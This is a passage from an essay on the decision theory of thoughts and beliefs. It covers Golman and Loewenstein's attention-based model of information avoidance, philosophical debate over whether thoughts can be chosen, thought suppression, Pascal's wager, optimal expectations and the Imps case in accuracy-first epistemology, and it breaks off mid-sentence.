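The agent ranks lotteries over cognitive states, and her ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, including independence. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) develop the model further in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*. They grant that people may weight probabilities unevenly in these lotteries, as they may in lotteries over money, but leave this out to keep the model simple.

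The axioms guarantee that there is a utility function over cognitive states, but they don't give its form. Golman and Loewenstein propose one in which beliefs count to the extent that the agent pays attention to them, some beliefs are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, and uncertainty is generally unpleasant. A function with these features is:

u(π, w) = Σₓ π(x) × v(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ × [Σₐ πᵢ(a) × vᵢ(a) − H(πᵢ)]

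The first sum is the expected value of material outcomes x, such as money, and doesn't depend on attention. The second sum is over the questions i, where πᵢ(a) is the probability the agent gives to answer a, and vᵢ(a) is the valence of that answer, meaning how good or bad it feels to believe it. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which equals −Σₐ πᵢ(a) × ln πᵢ(a). It is zero when she is certain of the answer and highest when she thinks all the answers are equally likely. The attention weight wᵢ multiplies the whole bracket, so when she stops thinking about a question, she gets relief from both an unpleasant belief and unpleasant uncertainty about it.

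This form requires more of her preferences than the axioms do. Doubling her attention to a question must double its effect on her. For a given amount of attention, an even chance between two answers must be equally uncomfortable whatever the question is about. She must also prefer being certain of an answer to being unsure among answers that are no better, although she may prefer uncertainty to being certain of the worst one. Finally, how she feels about one question can't depend on what she believes about another. This condition is doubtful, because how it feels to think that a tumour is malignant depends on whether one believes doctors can treat it. To allow for this, we would have to combine the two questions into one.

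Suppose that, for the biopsy patient, believing the tumour is benign has a valence of 2 and believing it is malignant has a valence of −10. She gives "benign" a probability of 0.7, so the bracket comes to 1.4 − 3 − 0.61 = −2.21. If her attention weight is 1 at home and 0.2 at the cinema, the question lowers her utility by 2.21 at home but only 0.44 at the cinema. That difference can explain her choice, even though her beliefs are the same in both places.

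### When people want to know

An agent who decides to find something out is choosing a lottery over cognitive states, because she doesn't know what she will learn. Golman and colleagues define her desire for the answer to a question as the expected utility of having it, minus the utility of going without:

D = Σₐ π⁰(a) × U(πᵃ, wᵃ | S) − U(π⁰, w⁰ | S)

π⁰ and w⁰ are her present beliefs and attention, and πᵃ and wᵃ are her beliefs and attention after learning that the answer is a. S is the set of courses of action open to her afterwards, and U is the utility of the best of them. If she cared only about material outcomes, D would be the ordinary value of information. In this model, learning the answer can also affect her by making her more certain and changing what she pays attention to.

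Suppose the hospital posts the biopsy result online on Wednesday, and nothing the patient could do before Friday depends on it. If reading the result would raise her attention weight from 1 to 2 whatever it says, her utility after reading it would average 2 × (1.4 − 3) = −3.2, compared with −2.21 if she doesn't look. D is therefore −0.99, and she leaves the result unread. If her attention stayed the same, certainty would spare her 0.61 of discomfort, which measures her curiosity. But reading the result would also double her attention to a question she expects to find painful, lowering her utility by 1.6.

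If she were 95 per cent sure that the tumour was benign, D would be +1.60 and she would look at once. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, call this an "ostrich effect", in which people seek information about things they like thinking about and avoid information about things they don't. The patient shows it even though she follows Bayes' rule and can't expect her beliefs to improve. Eliaz and Spiegler's argument doesn't apply to her, because hearing news affects her attention as well as her beliefs. If two patients are equally sure they are ill, the one who has just come from the doctor will think about it more.

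Curiosity can also outweigh the fear of bad news. Suppose a message from the hospital has already raised the patient's attention weight to 1.8, and reading the result would raise it only to 2. With "benign" at 0.7 again, D is now +0.78. She will brood either way, so she may as well end the uncertainty. Golman and colleagues describe an employee in the same position, who fears reading her manager's evaluation but may read it because she can't forget that it is there.

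The attention weights in these examples were given. Golman and Loewenstein make them depend on how important and salient the question is, and on how surprising any news about it is. A question is important to the extent that the agent's utility varies with the answer, even if knowing the answer wouldn't help her decide anything. Salience depends on the context. An employee's own performance becomes more salient when a colleague gets feedback, and less salient after a few days or while the employee is absorbed in work. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's new belief from her old one, which measures how much the news changed her beliefs. If she becomes certain of an answer, surprise equals ln(1/π), where π is the probability she gave that answer before. Surprise fades as she gets used to the news.

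Surprise complicates the ostrich effect. The calculations above assumed that good and bad news raise attention equally. Suppose instead that attention starts at 1 and rises by the amount of surprise. If the patient is 95 per cent sure that the tumour is benign, good news raises her attention by 0.05 and bad news raises it by 3. D is then −1.20, so she refuses to look although she is almost sure the news is good. If she were 95 per cent sure that it was malignant, D would be about zero. So whether she prefers to look when good news is likely depends on how strongly attention responds to surprise. The model more clearly predicts that people will be keener to look if the possible answers are more pleasant to think about.

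### Experiments on the demand for information

Golman and colleagues tested three predictions of the model in five online experiments with 2,361 participants. None of the information offered could help participants make a decision, so a standard expected utility maximiser would have been indifferent to it.

| Experiment | Information on offer | What the researchers varied | When people wanted it more |
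|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Answer to a riddle | Importance of the question | When it felt more important |
| 1B | Answer to a riddle | Time since the question arose | When it had arisen more recently |
| 2A | Own performance on a test | Importance of the question | When it felt more important |
| 2B | Own performance on a test | Time since the question arose | When it had arisen more recently |
| 2C | Own performance on a test | How good the feedback could be | When they expected better news |

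The riddles separate curiosity from the wish for good news, since no answer to a riddle is good or bad news. Theories based only on anticipation predict that people won't care whether they learn such an answer. Other theories allow people to want uncertainty resolved for its own sake, but make this desire depend only on the probabilities. Golman and colleagues give the example of two football games that have gone into overtime with the same chances of each result. These theories imply that a viewer would be equally curious about both games, even if she has watched one from the start and has only just tuned in to the other. The experiments on recency are evidence against this, although a delay may also reduce people's interest for reasons that have little to do with attention.

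Experiment 2C tests the ostrich effect most directly, and participants wanted feedback more when they expected it to be good. The researchers argue that no other theory explains all five results. The results support the general idea that attention affects what people want to know, but they don't single out one utility function. Any theory in which attention increases curiosity and people like to dwell on good news would make the same predictions, whether or not it used entropy to measure uncertainty. The experiments also used information with no practical value, whereas people who decline a genetic test give up information that could help them.

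Other economists had made similar predictions with different models. Golman and colleagues note that Eliaz and Spiegler's criticism doesn't apply to a 2009 model by Karlsson and others, because it assumes that beliefs affect people less when they haven't received information. Models by Bénabou and Tirole and by Kőszegi predict a different pattern, in which people avoid information when they have high self-confidence rather than when they expect the worst.

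### Ranking cognitive states and choosing information

The agent in Golman and Loewenstein's model ranks cognitive states but doesn't choose them directly. She chooses actions, such as whether to read a report or place a bet, and the resulting importance, salience and surprise determine what she pays attention to. Golman and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat beliefs or attention as freely chosen.

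Gambles show how this works when there is nothing to find out yet. According to Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, gambling on something makes the open questions about it more important to the gambler, and so draws her attention to them. Suppose a bet on a football match would raise her attention weight from 0.5 to 1, and the bracket for the question of who will win is −2. The extra attention lowers her utility by 1, so she should turn the bet down unless she expects to gain more than that from it. If the bracket is +2 because she loves thinking about the match, she has a reason to bet even at slightly unfavourable odds. In both cases she is choosing whether to bet, and her preferences about her thoughts are one of her reasons.

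A cognitive state also describes thoughts only roughly. The attention weight represents how much the biopsy patient attends to the question, not which answer she dwells on. At nine o'clock she may think that the tumour is probably benign, and at ten that it may be malignant, without changing her mind about the probabilities. If she attends to the question equally both times, the function assigns her the same utility, although she would much rather have the first thought than the second. The function also doesn't easily cover thoughts that don't answer any question, such as when a man pictures the sea to calm himself.

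Some newer models do let people choose what to attend to. In "Emotional Inattention", Lukas Bolte and Collin Raymond treat attention as something an agent directs partly for pleasure. If the function above allowed this without limit, the agent would give no attention to questions with a negative bracket and as much as possible to questions with a positive one. The model therefore needs something that limits how she directs her attention. One candidate is the harm from bad decisions, since someone who never thinks about her debts will miss a payment. But this doesn't explain why the biopsy patient can't put the tumour out of her mind, since she has no decision to make about it before Friday.

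## Whether a thought can be chosen

If people can direct their attention partly for pleasure, then some of their thinking is up to them. But according to a well-known argument, people can't choose a thought the way they choose a film. To choose one thought over others, they have to compare them, which requires having the content of each in mind. By then they have already had the thoughts, so it is too late to choose which one to have.

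A man on a long train journey wants something pleasant to think about. He considers the sea, his childhood bedroom and the plot of a novel. He can't go through this list without thinking about everything on it, whereas he could read a menu without eating anything. And if he would most enjoy thinking about an old friend who doesn't come to mind, he can't choose to think about her.

### Ryle and Strawson

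One source of the argument is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle was attacking the theory that a movement is voluntary because an act of will comes before it. He asked whether the act of will is voluntary too. If it isn't, it can hardly make the movement voluntary. If it is, another act of will must come before it, and so on without end. The same kind of regress arises for thoughts. If a person had to choose each thought using an earlier one, she would have to choose the earlier one as well, and she could never begin. So some of her thoughts must be unchosen, though the regress doesn't show how many.

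Strawson (2003) argues in *Mental ballistics* that nearly all thoughts just happen. The title compares a train of thought to a projectile, which nobody can steer in flight. Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson allows that people can make an effort of will and prepare their minds for a thought, for instance by concentrating on a problem. After that they can only wait for something to come to mind. In one example, Strawson resolves to think something without yet knowing what. He then thinks that swifts live their lives on the wing, though he hadn't intended to have that particular thought.

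Strawson relies partly on how thinking feels to him, and Seli doubts that such feelings are good evidence. Seli cites a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which a participant and the researchers' accomplice together moved a cursor over a screen showing about 50 objects. The participant rated how much she had intended each stop. The accomplice secretly forced some of the stops, but participants rated even these as more intended when they had heard the object's name shortly beforehand. Seli suggests that if people can feel that they intended something they didn't do, someone who believes that his thoughts merely happen to him may feel passive because of that belief. The same doubt applies to anyone who feels sure that she chose what to think.

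### Candidates, repetitions and descriptions

The argument assumes that a person must consider the alternatives before choosing one, which decision theorists don't usually require. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his rifle to the wind. The marksman controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of joint positions, though he has considered none of them. His aim is a choice because it depends on what he wants and believes. If he wanted to miss, he would point the rifle elsewhere.

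Perhaps people choose some of their thoughts this way, without reviewing the candidates. But those thoughts would have to depend on their desires, as the marksman's aim does, and many thoughts don't. The biopsy patient thinks about the tumour despite wanting not to.

Even when a person does review the candidates, considering a thought as a candidate may not be the same as thinking it in earnest. When the man on the train considers thinking about the sea, he already has a thought about the sea, but it lasts a second and doesn't calm him. He wants to picture the waves for ten minutes. Similarly, a juror can consider the possibility that a witness lied before she concludes that he did.

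This distinction doesn't help someone who wants to keep a content out of her mind altogether. When the biopsy patient considers whether to think about the tumour, she is already thinking about it. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for choosing to avoid a thought than for choosing to have one.

The argument also leaves out the difference between a thought and its content. The same content can come to mind more than once. The man on the train didn't choose the thought that first suggested the sea to him, but he can choose to keep picturing the sea, or to picture it again after lunch. In *Mental Action*, Peacocke describes someone who recites the American pledge of allegiance in imagination. She knows which words she is aiming at, directs her thoughts towards them and corrects herself if she goes wrong. Because she has learned the pledge, she can think it through whenever she likes.

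Finally, a person can pick out a thought by description, without having its content in mind. In one of Seli's examples, someone decides to work out 1216 ÷ 8. She is aiming at the thought of the answer, but she doesn't yet know that the answer is 152. Seli compares this to turning on a washing machine, where a person knows that the clothes will tumble but not which way each sock will go. He thinks it unreasonable to count thinking as something people do only if they know beforehand exactly what they will think, since people who already knew that wouldn't need to think.

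Seli's reply is a convincing defence of mental action, but it is less convincing as evidence that she chose the thought that the answer is 152. Before doing the sum, she could decide whether to do it, but she couldn't compare thinking that the answer is 152 with thinking that it is 153 and pick the first because it is correct.

Peacocke explains how one event can be both intentional and unplanned. Most philosophers of action accept that actions are intentional only under some descriptions. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man turns on the light and alerts a prowler he knows nothing about. He turns on the light intentionally but doesn't alert the prowler intentionally. Peacocke applies this to someone who needs an adjective for a word game and thinks of "squishy". She intentionally thinks of an adjective, but she has no intention to think of "squishy" in particular until it occurs to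 her.

So the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that nobody can select a thought for its particular content if that content has never been in her mind. This limit applies to every new idea and every answer she doesn't yet know, but not to a thought she wants to have again or one she can reach by looking for whatever fits a description.

### Seven animals beginning with g

The philosopher Alfred Mele uses the task of thinking of seven animals whose names begin with g to separate what a person does from what happens in her mind as a result. If you try it, "goat" and "giraffe" may come to mind at once, then "gorilla" after a pause, then "jaguar", which you reject. You keep count, repeat the names to yourself to remember them, and try imagining a zoo. You do all of this intentionally, but you don't think of a gorilla by first deciding to think of one.

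Mele holds that, strictly speaking, you can't try to think of the seven names, but you can try to bring it about that you think of them, and you can succeed. Seli reports that Mele makes the same distinction about memory. To recall what he had for dinner on a certain day, Mele asks himself what else he did that day and hopes that this will remind him of the dinner.

Someone like Strawson would emphasize the pause before "gorilla" comes to mind, when you can only wait, but you can change the probability of each answer by choosing how to search. Imagining a farm makes "goose" more likely, and imagining the African savannah makes "gazelle" more likely. Once "gorilla" has come to mind, you can also decide whether to count it, whether to repeat it, and whether to look for more apes.

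According to Peacocke, it is no longer controversial that mental actions exist, but philosophers still disagree about how much of thinking consists of them. Some count judgments and decisions as actions. Strawson and Thomas Metzinger count much less of thinking as action, and Metzinger has argued from empirical research that people are not active in two thirds of their conscious mental lives. Several recent authors, including Sebastian Watzl, Wayne Wu and Yair Levy, take paying attention to be the basic mental action, which all the others involve. This fits the animal task well, since most of what you do in it is direct your attention and keep it from wandering.

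### What the options are

Decision theory needs a more exact answer than "mostly attention", because an agent's expected utilities depend on how we describe her options. Schwarz imagines someone who comes across a blueberry bush in the woods but can't rule out that its berries are poisonous tutsan berries. If we list "eat a blueberry" among his options, its expected utility will be high, because blueberries aren't poisonous. That description leaves out the risk of poisoning, which "eat a berry from this bush" includes. Schwarz concludes that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of.

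On one precise account, a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. Deciding to eat from a bush can't make someone certain that he will eat a blueberry. Similarly, deciding to think of seven animals can't make you certain that you will.

In the earlier biopsy example, an evening at home was worth 10 to the patient without the thought of the tumour and 2 with it, and staying in had an expected utility of 4.4, against 7.0 for the cinema. Now suppose we add a third option, "stay at home and don't think about the tumour". Its expected utility is 10, because its description rules out the thought, so we would have to advise her to choose it. This advice is useless for the reason Schwarz gives for the berries. She is unsure whether the thought will come, so it belongs in the outcomes. She can choose to stay at home and *try* not to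 think about the tumour, and the expected utility of that depends on what is likely to happen when she tries.

The option a person chooses is usually a topic, a question or an attempt, and the resulting thought is part of the outcome. She can decide to go over her holiday plans, to ask herself where she left her keys, or to look for a rhyme for "silver". How good the decision is depends on what she is likely to think as a result and how much she would like to think it.

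People do seem to plan their thinking this way. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024) gave participants a puzzle with a gap and six pieces that might fill it. Larger pieces were worth more points, but only if they fitted, and participants had to rotate a piece in their minds to find out. In the researchers' model, thinking about each piece is a separate option. Thinking about a piece doesn't change the puzzle, but it produces an observation, such as "this one doesn't fit". The thinker picks a piece by its size, before she knows what she will conclude about it. In two experiments, participants prioritized the pieces that looked most valuable. In three others, where it was more useful to know which pieces to avoid, they prioritized those that looked least valuable.

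Attempts aren't a perfect solution. Schwarz points out that someone could be unsure what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it. Descriptions such as "try to hit the target" are also too coarse to distinguish the marksman's thousands of possible aims. Schwarz therefore represents each decision an agent can make by a label, say X, that describes nothing. When she chooses X, she becomes certain of X and of nothing else about the world. She learns from experience what tends to follow X, for example that a movement to the left follows it nine times in ten. For Schwarz, these decisions include visualising a scene, focusing on one's breath and shifting one's attention.

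Schwarz's model can apply to thinking even when the thinker can't describe what she is doing. An insomniac may have found a way of letting her mind wander that usually brings on drowsy, harmless images. If she calls it "trying to relax", that description also covers a dozen other things that don't work. But she can do it at will and knows roughly how often it succeeds, which is all the model requires. Schwarz assumes that an agent doesn't care about the labels for their own sake, so if the insomniac finds the exercise tiring, we should count her tiredness as part of the outcome, along with the images.

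Schwarz thinks it does little harm in practice to describe options in ordinary terms when the chance of failure is too small to affect the decision. Some thoughts meet this standard. For example, if you decide to say the word "lemon" silently to yourself, you will almost certainly do it. According to Seli, inner speech, supposing something and forming a mental image typically feel fully like one's own doing, whereas judgments, memories and creative ideas feel only partly so. A decision theorist can safely treat saying "lemon" as an option, even though you had the word in mind before you decided to say it, but she can't treat finding a rhyme or remembering a name this way.

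### Thoughts that can't be had or avoided by aiming at them

Trying to think of something can at least be expected to help, but with some mental states, trying makes success less likely. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called them states that are essentially by-products, because they come about only as side effects of actions people take for other reasons. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep tends to stay awake, and someone who tries to be spontaneous tends to become self-conscious. Elster also discussed the wish to forget. A man who sets out to forget an insult has to keep it in mind to know what to forget.

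People can still reach some of these states indirectly. A sleeping pill works even if the person takes it in order to sleep. Trying to produce the state directly, by an effort of will, fails. Keeping a thought out of mind is often like this, because checking for the thought brings it back. If the biopsy patient gets absorbed in a film, she doesn't check whether she is still thinking about the biopsy.

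Wegner and his colleagues tested whether people can suppress a thought in 1987. In their first experiment, participants spent five minutes saying aloud whatever came into their minds. The researchers told one group to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they said "white bear" or thought of one. On average, they thought of the bear more than once a minute. For the next five minutes they were allowed to think of it, and they did so more often than a group that had been told to think of it from the start. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. Their thoughts of the bear rebounded less afterwards.

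The experiment shows that people can't keep a simple, harmless thought out of mind for five minutes just by resolving to. It doesn't show that trying to suppress a thought always makes it more frequent at the time. Without the instruction, participants probably wouldn't have thought of a white bear during those five minutes, but the instruction also gave them the idea. The rebound suggests that trying to suppress a thought also makes it more frequent later. Having the Volkswagen to think about helped, which makes sense if it is easier to try to have one thought than to avoid another.

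All this can go into an expected utility calculation. Suppose that if the biopsy patient stays at home and tries not to think about the tumour, the chance that she will think about it rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Her expected utility is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, compared with 4.4 if she stays at home without trying. Trying not to have the thought is one of her options, but on these invented numbers it is the worst, because it raises the chance of a thought she wants to avoid. She does better to choose something that makes the thought less likely, and the cinema, at 7.0, remains her best option.

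Some thoughts that people want to have are also by-products. A composer can't write a melody that surprises her by deciding which notes will do so. She can sit at the piano every morning, and perhaps the best way to be surprised there is to get interested in something else.

### Selection by reward

What a person likes can also affect what she thinks without her choosing or even trying. The psychologist B. F. Skinner regarded thinking as behaviour, which becomes more or less frequent depending on its consequences. Similar thoughts will come more often if a thought brings relief or pleasure, and less often if it brings dread.

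In a simple model of how this might work, one part of the brain generates a thought and another part evaluates it. If the evaluation is good, the thought persists, leads to further thoughts and may guide action. If it is bad, the thought fades and the generator produces a new one. Over time, the generator learns to produce thoughts that are evaluated well. The man on the train would think of his office, feel a slight discomfort, lose the thought, and find himself thinking about the sea, without any part of his brain having to compare the two thoughts beforehand.

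Such a model avoids the argument that the choice comes too late, because in the model the thought comes before the evaluation. The evaluation can't prevent a thought that has already occurred, but it can cut that thought short and make later thoughts with the same content more or less likely. The model also avoids Ryle's regress, since no earlier thought has to select the one that arrives.

The model has trouble explaining why people have so many unpleasant thoughts. It implies that the biopsy patient's worry should have faded long ago. Some psychologists reply that worrying has hidden rewards. One theory is that people worry in words, which displace mental images that would upset them more. Another is that people who are already worried avoid a sudden drop in mood when bad news comes. These explanations may be right, but if a theorist can always find a hidden reward, no thought could count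 as evidence against the model. Another possibility is that threats capture a person's attention, as an itch does, however unpleasant it is to attend to them.

Even where the model works, it doesn't describe a choice between options. The debtor would rather not think about her debts, but on the last day of the month she would prefer to think about them for ten minutes, because otherwise she will miss a payment. Yet each time the thought comes, it makes her anxious and her attention moves to something else. Reward and punishment select comfortable thoughts, whether or not she judges them the best ones to have. If the bank tells her that she will owe a large fine unless she pays today, she can respond to that information by deciding at once to sit down with her statements. But her habit of avoiding the thought will change only after she has faced her debts several times and felt better for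 it.

Little is known about how easily people learn which mental actions bring good results. In *The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior*, Hitchcock and Frank (2024) compared this with learning which bodily actions bring good results. They ran two online experiments with 150 people each and analysed data from 125 and 138 of them respectively, after excluding those who performed at chance or gave the same response for 50 trials in a row. In the first experiment, participants saw an abstract image and two numbers, such as 18 and 3, and could type either the sum or the difference. For each image, one operation was more likely to win money or avoid a loss, and participants had to find out which by trial and error. With some images, the better operation succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 10 per cent. In the comparison task, participants typed letters from either the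 top or the bottom of the screen, with the same chances of success.

The numbers changed on every trial, so participants had to learn that adding was rewarded, rather than thinking of a particular number such as "21". On average, they picked the better action less often in the arithmetic task than in the typing task, both while they were learning and in a later test without feedback. The second experiment found the same result with a different mental task, putting letters in alphabetical or reverse order, so the cause isn't just that people find arithmetic hard. But between 33 and 39 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment and the phase, did better with the mental actions.

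Hitchcock and Frank also fitted a model in which people gradually forget what they have learned about an action's value. Forgetting was faster for mental actions, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. They suggest that doing a sum may use some of the working memory that people need to link the reward to the decision to add. They don't expect the result to hold for mental processes such as shifting attention, which don't involve manipulating something in the mind. They also found no sign that participants who learned mental actions poorly were more prone to brooding. The tasks had no emotional content, so the results do little to explain why it is hard to stop worrying.

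Deliberate choice, as well as reward and punishment, shaped the participants' thoughts. They knew that they could add or subtract, and once they had learned which was better, they could decide to do it. Adding was an option, and the resulting sum was part of the outcome. Psychotherapists often combine deliberate choice and reward in a similar way. For example, a patient who worries can't simply choose to be in the habit of turning her attention to the present moment. Her therapist may ask her to practise it, which she can choose to do, in the hope that the relief this brings will eventually make it a habit.

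## Choosing beliefs and intentions for their payoffs

A patient who practises turning her attention to the present hopes to form a habit that does her good. Beliefs and intentions are also lasting states that can benefit or harm the people who have them. But a belief can be pleasant to hold and still be false, and an intention can bring a reward even if the intended action would be foolish. These cases cast doubt on the idea that a rational agent should assess beliefs and intentions as she assesses actions, by the expected utility of having them.

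### Pascal's wager and a plain bribe

The best-known argument for a belief from its payoff is the wager in Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). If God exists, Pascal argued, believers gain infinite happiness, and if God doesn't exist, they lose very little. Let p be the probability that God exists and c the cost of believing if he doesn't. The expected utility of believing is then

p × ∞ − (1 − p) × c = ∞

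for any p above zero, while the expected utility of not believing is finite. Nothing in this calculation is evidence that God exists.

With infinite utility, the wager doesn't favour believing over tossing a coin to decide whether to believe. Someone who tosses the coin has half the believer's chance of infinite happiness, which is also worth infinitely much. But a similar argument works with finite numbers. If heaven is worth 1,000, p is 0.1 and c is 10, believing has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 10 = 91, compared with 0 for not believing.

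Pascal expected some readers to accept the argument and still be unable to believe. He advised them to behave as believers do, going to mass and taking holy water, until belief followed. These readers choose a course of behaviour and hope that belief will be the outcome.

A bribe raises the same issue without religion. Suppose a millionaire with a reliable brain scanner offers a woman $10,000 if she believes at noon tomorrow that Lisbon is the capital of Spain. The belief would do her little harm, but she knows the capital is Madrid, and she can't change her mind just by deciding to. Now suppose she can take a pill that produces the belief and wears off by evening. Taking it seems sensible. Philosophers disagree about whether the money is also a reason to *believe* that Lisbon is the capital.

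### Optimal expectations

Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the objective probabilities, partly because accurate beliefs lead to the best decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) object in *Optimal Expectations* that optimists get more pleasure from anticipation. Caplin and Leahy had already added anticipation to expected utility theory.

In their model, an agent has whatever beliefs maximise her well-being, which is her happiness at each time, including her anticipation, averaged over her life. Suppose she invests in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Leaving out a discount factor that applies to both terms, her well-being is

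W = ½ Σ π̂(s) × u(c(s)) + ½ Σ π(s) × u(c(s))

Here π(s) is the true probability of state s, π̂(s) is the probability she gives it, and c(s) is the amount she will be able to spend in that state. The first term measures how good the future looks to her, and the second measures how well things turn out on average. Her beliefs affect both terms, because they influence how she invests, and c(s) depends on her investments. Optimism makes the future look better but leads her to invest badly.

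To see how the two effects balance, suppose the true probability of success is 0.5. If the agent believes it is q, she gains 0.2q from pleasant anticipation and loses (q − 0.5)² through worse decisions.

| Believed probability q | Anticipation | Cost of worse decisions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

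The best belief is 0.6. Some optimism is worthwhile because accurate beliefs lead to the best decision, and a small error leads to one that is almost as good. Moving from 0.5 to 0.51 gains 0.002 in anticipation and loses only 0.0001 from the worse decision.

Brunnermeier and Parker show that an investor of this kind either puts more into a risky asset than someone with accurate beliefs would, or takes the opposite position. She may even buy an asset that, like a lottery ticket, loses money on average, because owning it lets her dream of a large win. In one of their examples, the true probability of a good return is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of investors believe it is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent believe it is 0.38 and bet against it. Both groups are equally well off.

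The model restricts what people can believe. An agent can overestimate her chance of winning a lottery, but she can't believe she will win without a ticket. She also revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, so her optimism comes from the probabilities she starts with, not from how she interprets new information.

It is harder to see how anyone could choose such beliefs. To work out that 0.6 is the best belief, an agent has to know that the true probability is 0.5, so she can't sincerely believe that it is 0.6. Even if she did come to believe 0.6, she could subtract 0.1 to recover the truth if she understood how her belief had arisen. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this problem by treating the process as "hard-wired and subconscious" and assuming that people are unaware of their bias. They speculate that people approach problems too optimistically, then think harder when mistakes would be serious.

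The agent in the model takes her beliefs to be accurate and chooses only how to invest, so she never chooses a belief for its payoff. The model is closer to the earlier account of selection by reward, in which pleasant thoughts persist without anyone comparing them.

Brunnermeier and Parker also describe a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which people foresee that their beliefs will become distorted. Workers choose an industry while their beliefs are accurate, knowing that they will later play down its dangers and may fail to invest in safety equipment. This is coherent because the distorted belief lies in the future, so a worker can count it among the outcomes of taking the job, just as the woman can count her mistake about Spain among the outcomes of taking the pill.

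### When the payoff is accuracy

Money and pleasant anticipation have nothing to do with whether a belief is true, but perhaps agents can sensibly choose beliefs by expected utility if they value only accuracy. Accuracy-first epistemologists take accuracy to be the fundamental good for beliefs, and try to show that following rules such as the laws of probability is a good way to achieve it. In 2013 Hilary Greaves challenged this programme with a case called Imps, which Konek and Levinstein discuss in detail in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017).

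Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence, or degree of belief, that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. Each therefore has a 50% chance of coming out if Emily is certain that there is a child on the grass, and will definitely come out if she is certain that there isn't.

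We can measure the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Emily has eleven propositions to consider, one about the child on the grass and ten about whether each child in the summerhouse will come out. If she is certain that there is a child on the grass, that credence has an inaccuracy of 0. Her best credence for each of the others is then 0.5, which has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whether or not that child comes out, so her total inaccuracy is 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child on the grass, that credence has an inaccuracy of 1, but she can be certain that the other ten children will come out, and she will be right, so her total inaccuracy is 1.

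More generally, if her credence in the child on the grass is y and her credences in the others match their chances, her expected loss is

(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2) × (1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

This rises all the way from y = 0 to y = 1, so the honest belief does worse than any other. With fewer than four children in the summerhouse, the honest belief would do best. The result also depends on how we measure accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure, one could construct a case in which the false belief does better.

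Philosophers can respond in several ways, and each has a drawback. One is to apply the theory only when the facts don't depend on the agent's credences, as its early versions assumed. The theory then doesn't cover Emily, or anyone else whose confidence affects her success. Another is to accept that Emily should deny what she plainly sees. This keeps the theory simple, but abandons the ordinary idea of rational belief that it was meant to explain. Greaves concludes, according to Konek and Levinstein, that whether a belief is rational doesn't depend on its consequences, even for accuracy. Emily can then keep her honest belief, but accuracy-first epistemologists lose their explanation of why she should.

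Konek and Levinstein try to keep the explanation by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. They argue that actions are good if they make the world match our desires, while beliefs are good if they match the world.

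They therefore judge Emily's credences against the world as it is once she has them. Suppose she denies that there is a child on the grass. She can still see the child and knows that the other ten are sure to come out, so she should regard being certain of all eleven as more accurate than her own state. If she instead believes that the child is there and gives each of the others a credence of 0.5, no other state looks more accurate to her, given the chances as they now are. They compare taking the bribe to giving your partner socks along with a pill that makes people want socks. The gift matches your partner's desires, but you changed those desires to fit it.

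This repair means that Emily should have credences that she knows are less accurate than others she could have adopted, since her loss is certain to be 2.5 when it could have been 1. It also gives her less guidance than she might expect from a decision theory. Konek and Levinstein compare Imps with other cases:

| Case | Chances, given credence x | Credence with the lowest expected loss | Credences the repair allows |
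|---|---|---|---|
| Imps | 1 − 0.5x that each summerhouse child comes out | 0 | 1 |
| A man jumps a chasm, and confidence helps him | x that he succeeds | 0 or 1 | Any |
| A boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence | 1 − x that she gets the promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A boss promotes only people whose credence is below 0.5 | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | None |

The man at the chasm gets no advice, because his evidence will support whatever credence he has. The employee in the last case can't be rational, because whatever her credence is, her evidence supports a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept this and say the fault lies with the world. They also argue that their theory is consequentialist in the sense that matters, because a belief's rationality still depends entirely on its estimated accuracy. Critics doubt that this is enough. Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy-based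 defences of the laws of probability and of conditionalisation work only with nonconsequentialist theories.

The distinction between acts and states explains why Imps resembles an ordinary bribe. Emily's reason for denying what she sees is practical, even though the reward is accuracy rather than money. As Konek and Levinstein point out, someone who cares only about accuracy may also have reason to read her sister's diary, but not reading it doesn't make her beliefs irrational.

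### Whether a payoff is a reason to believe

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something, but they can grant that a payoff is a good reason to make oneself believe it. Thomas Kelly and Nishi Shah have both defended this combination of views. Pamela Hieronymi has defended the related view that people can have reason to want or try to believe something they have no reason to believe.

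Shah's argument, applied to the bribe, goes roughly as follows:

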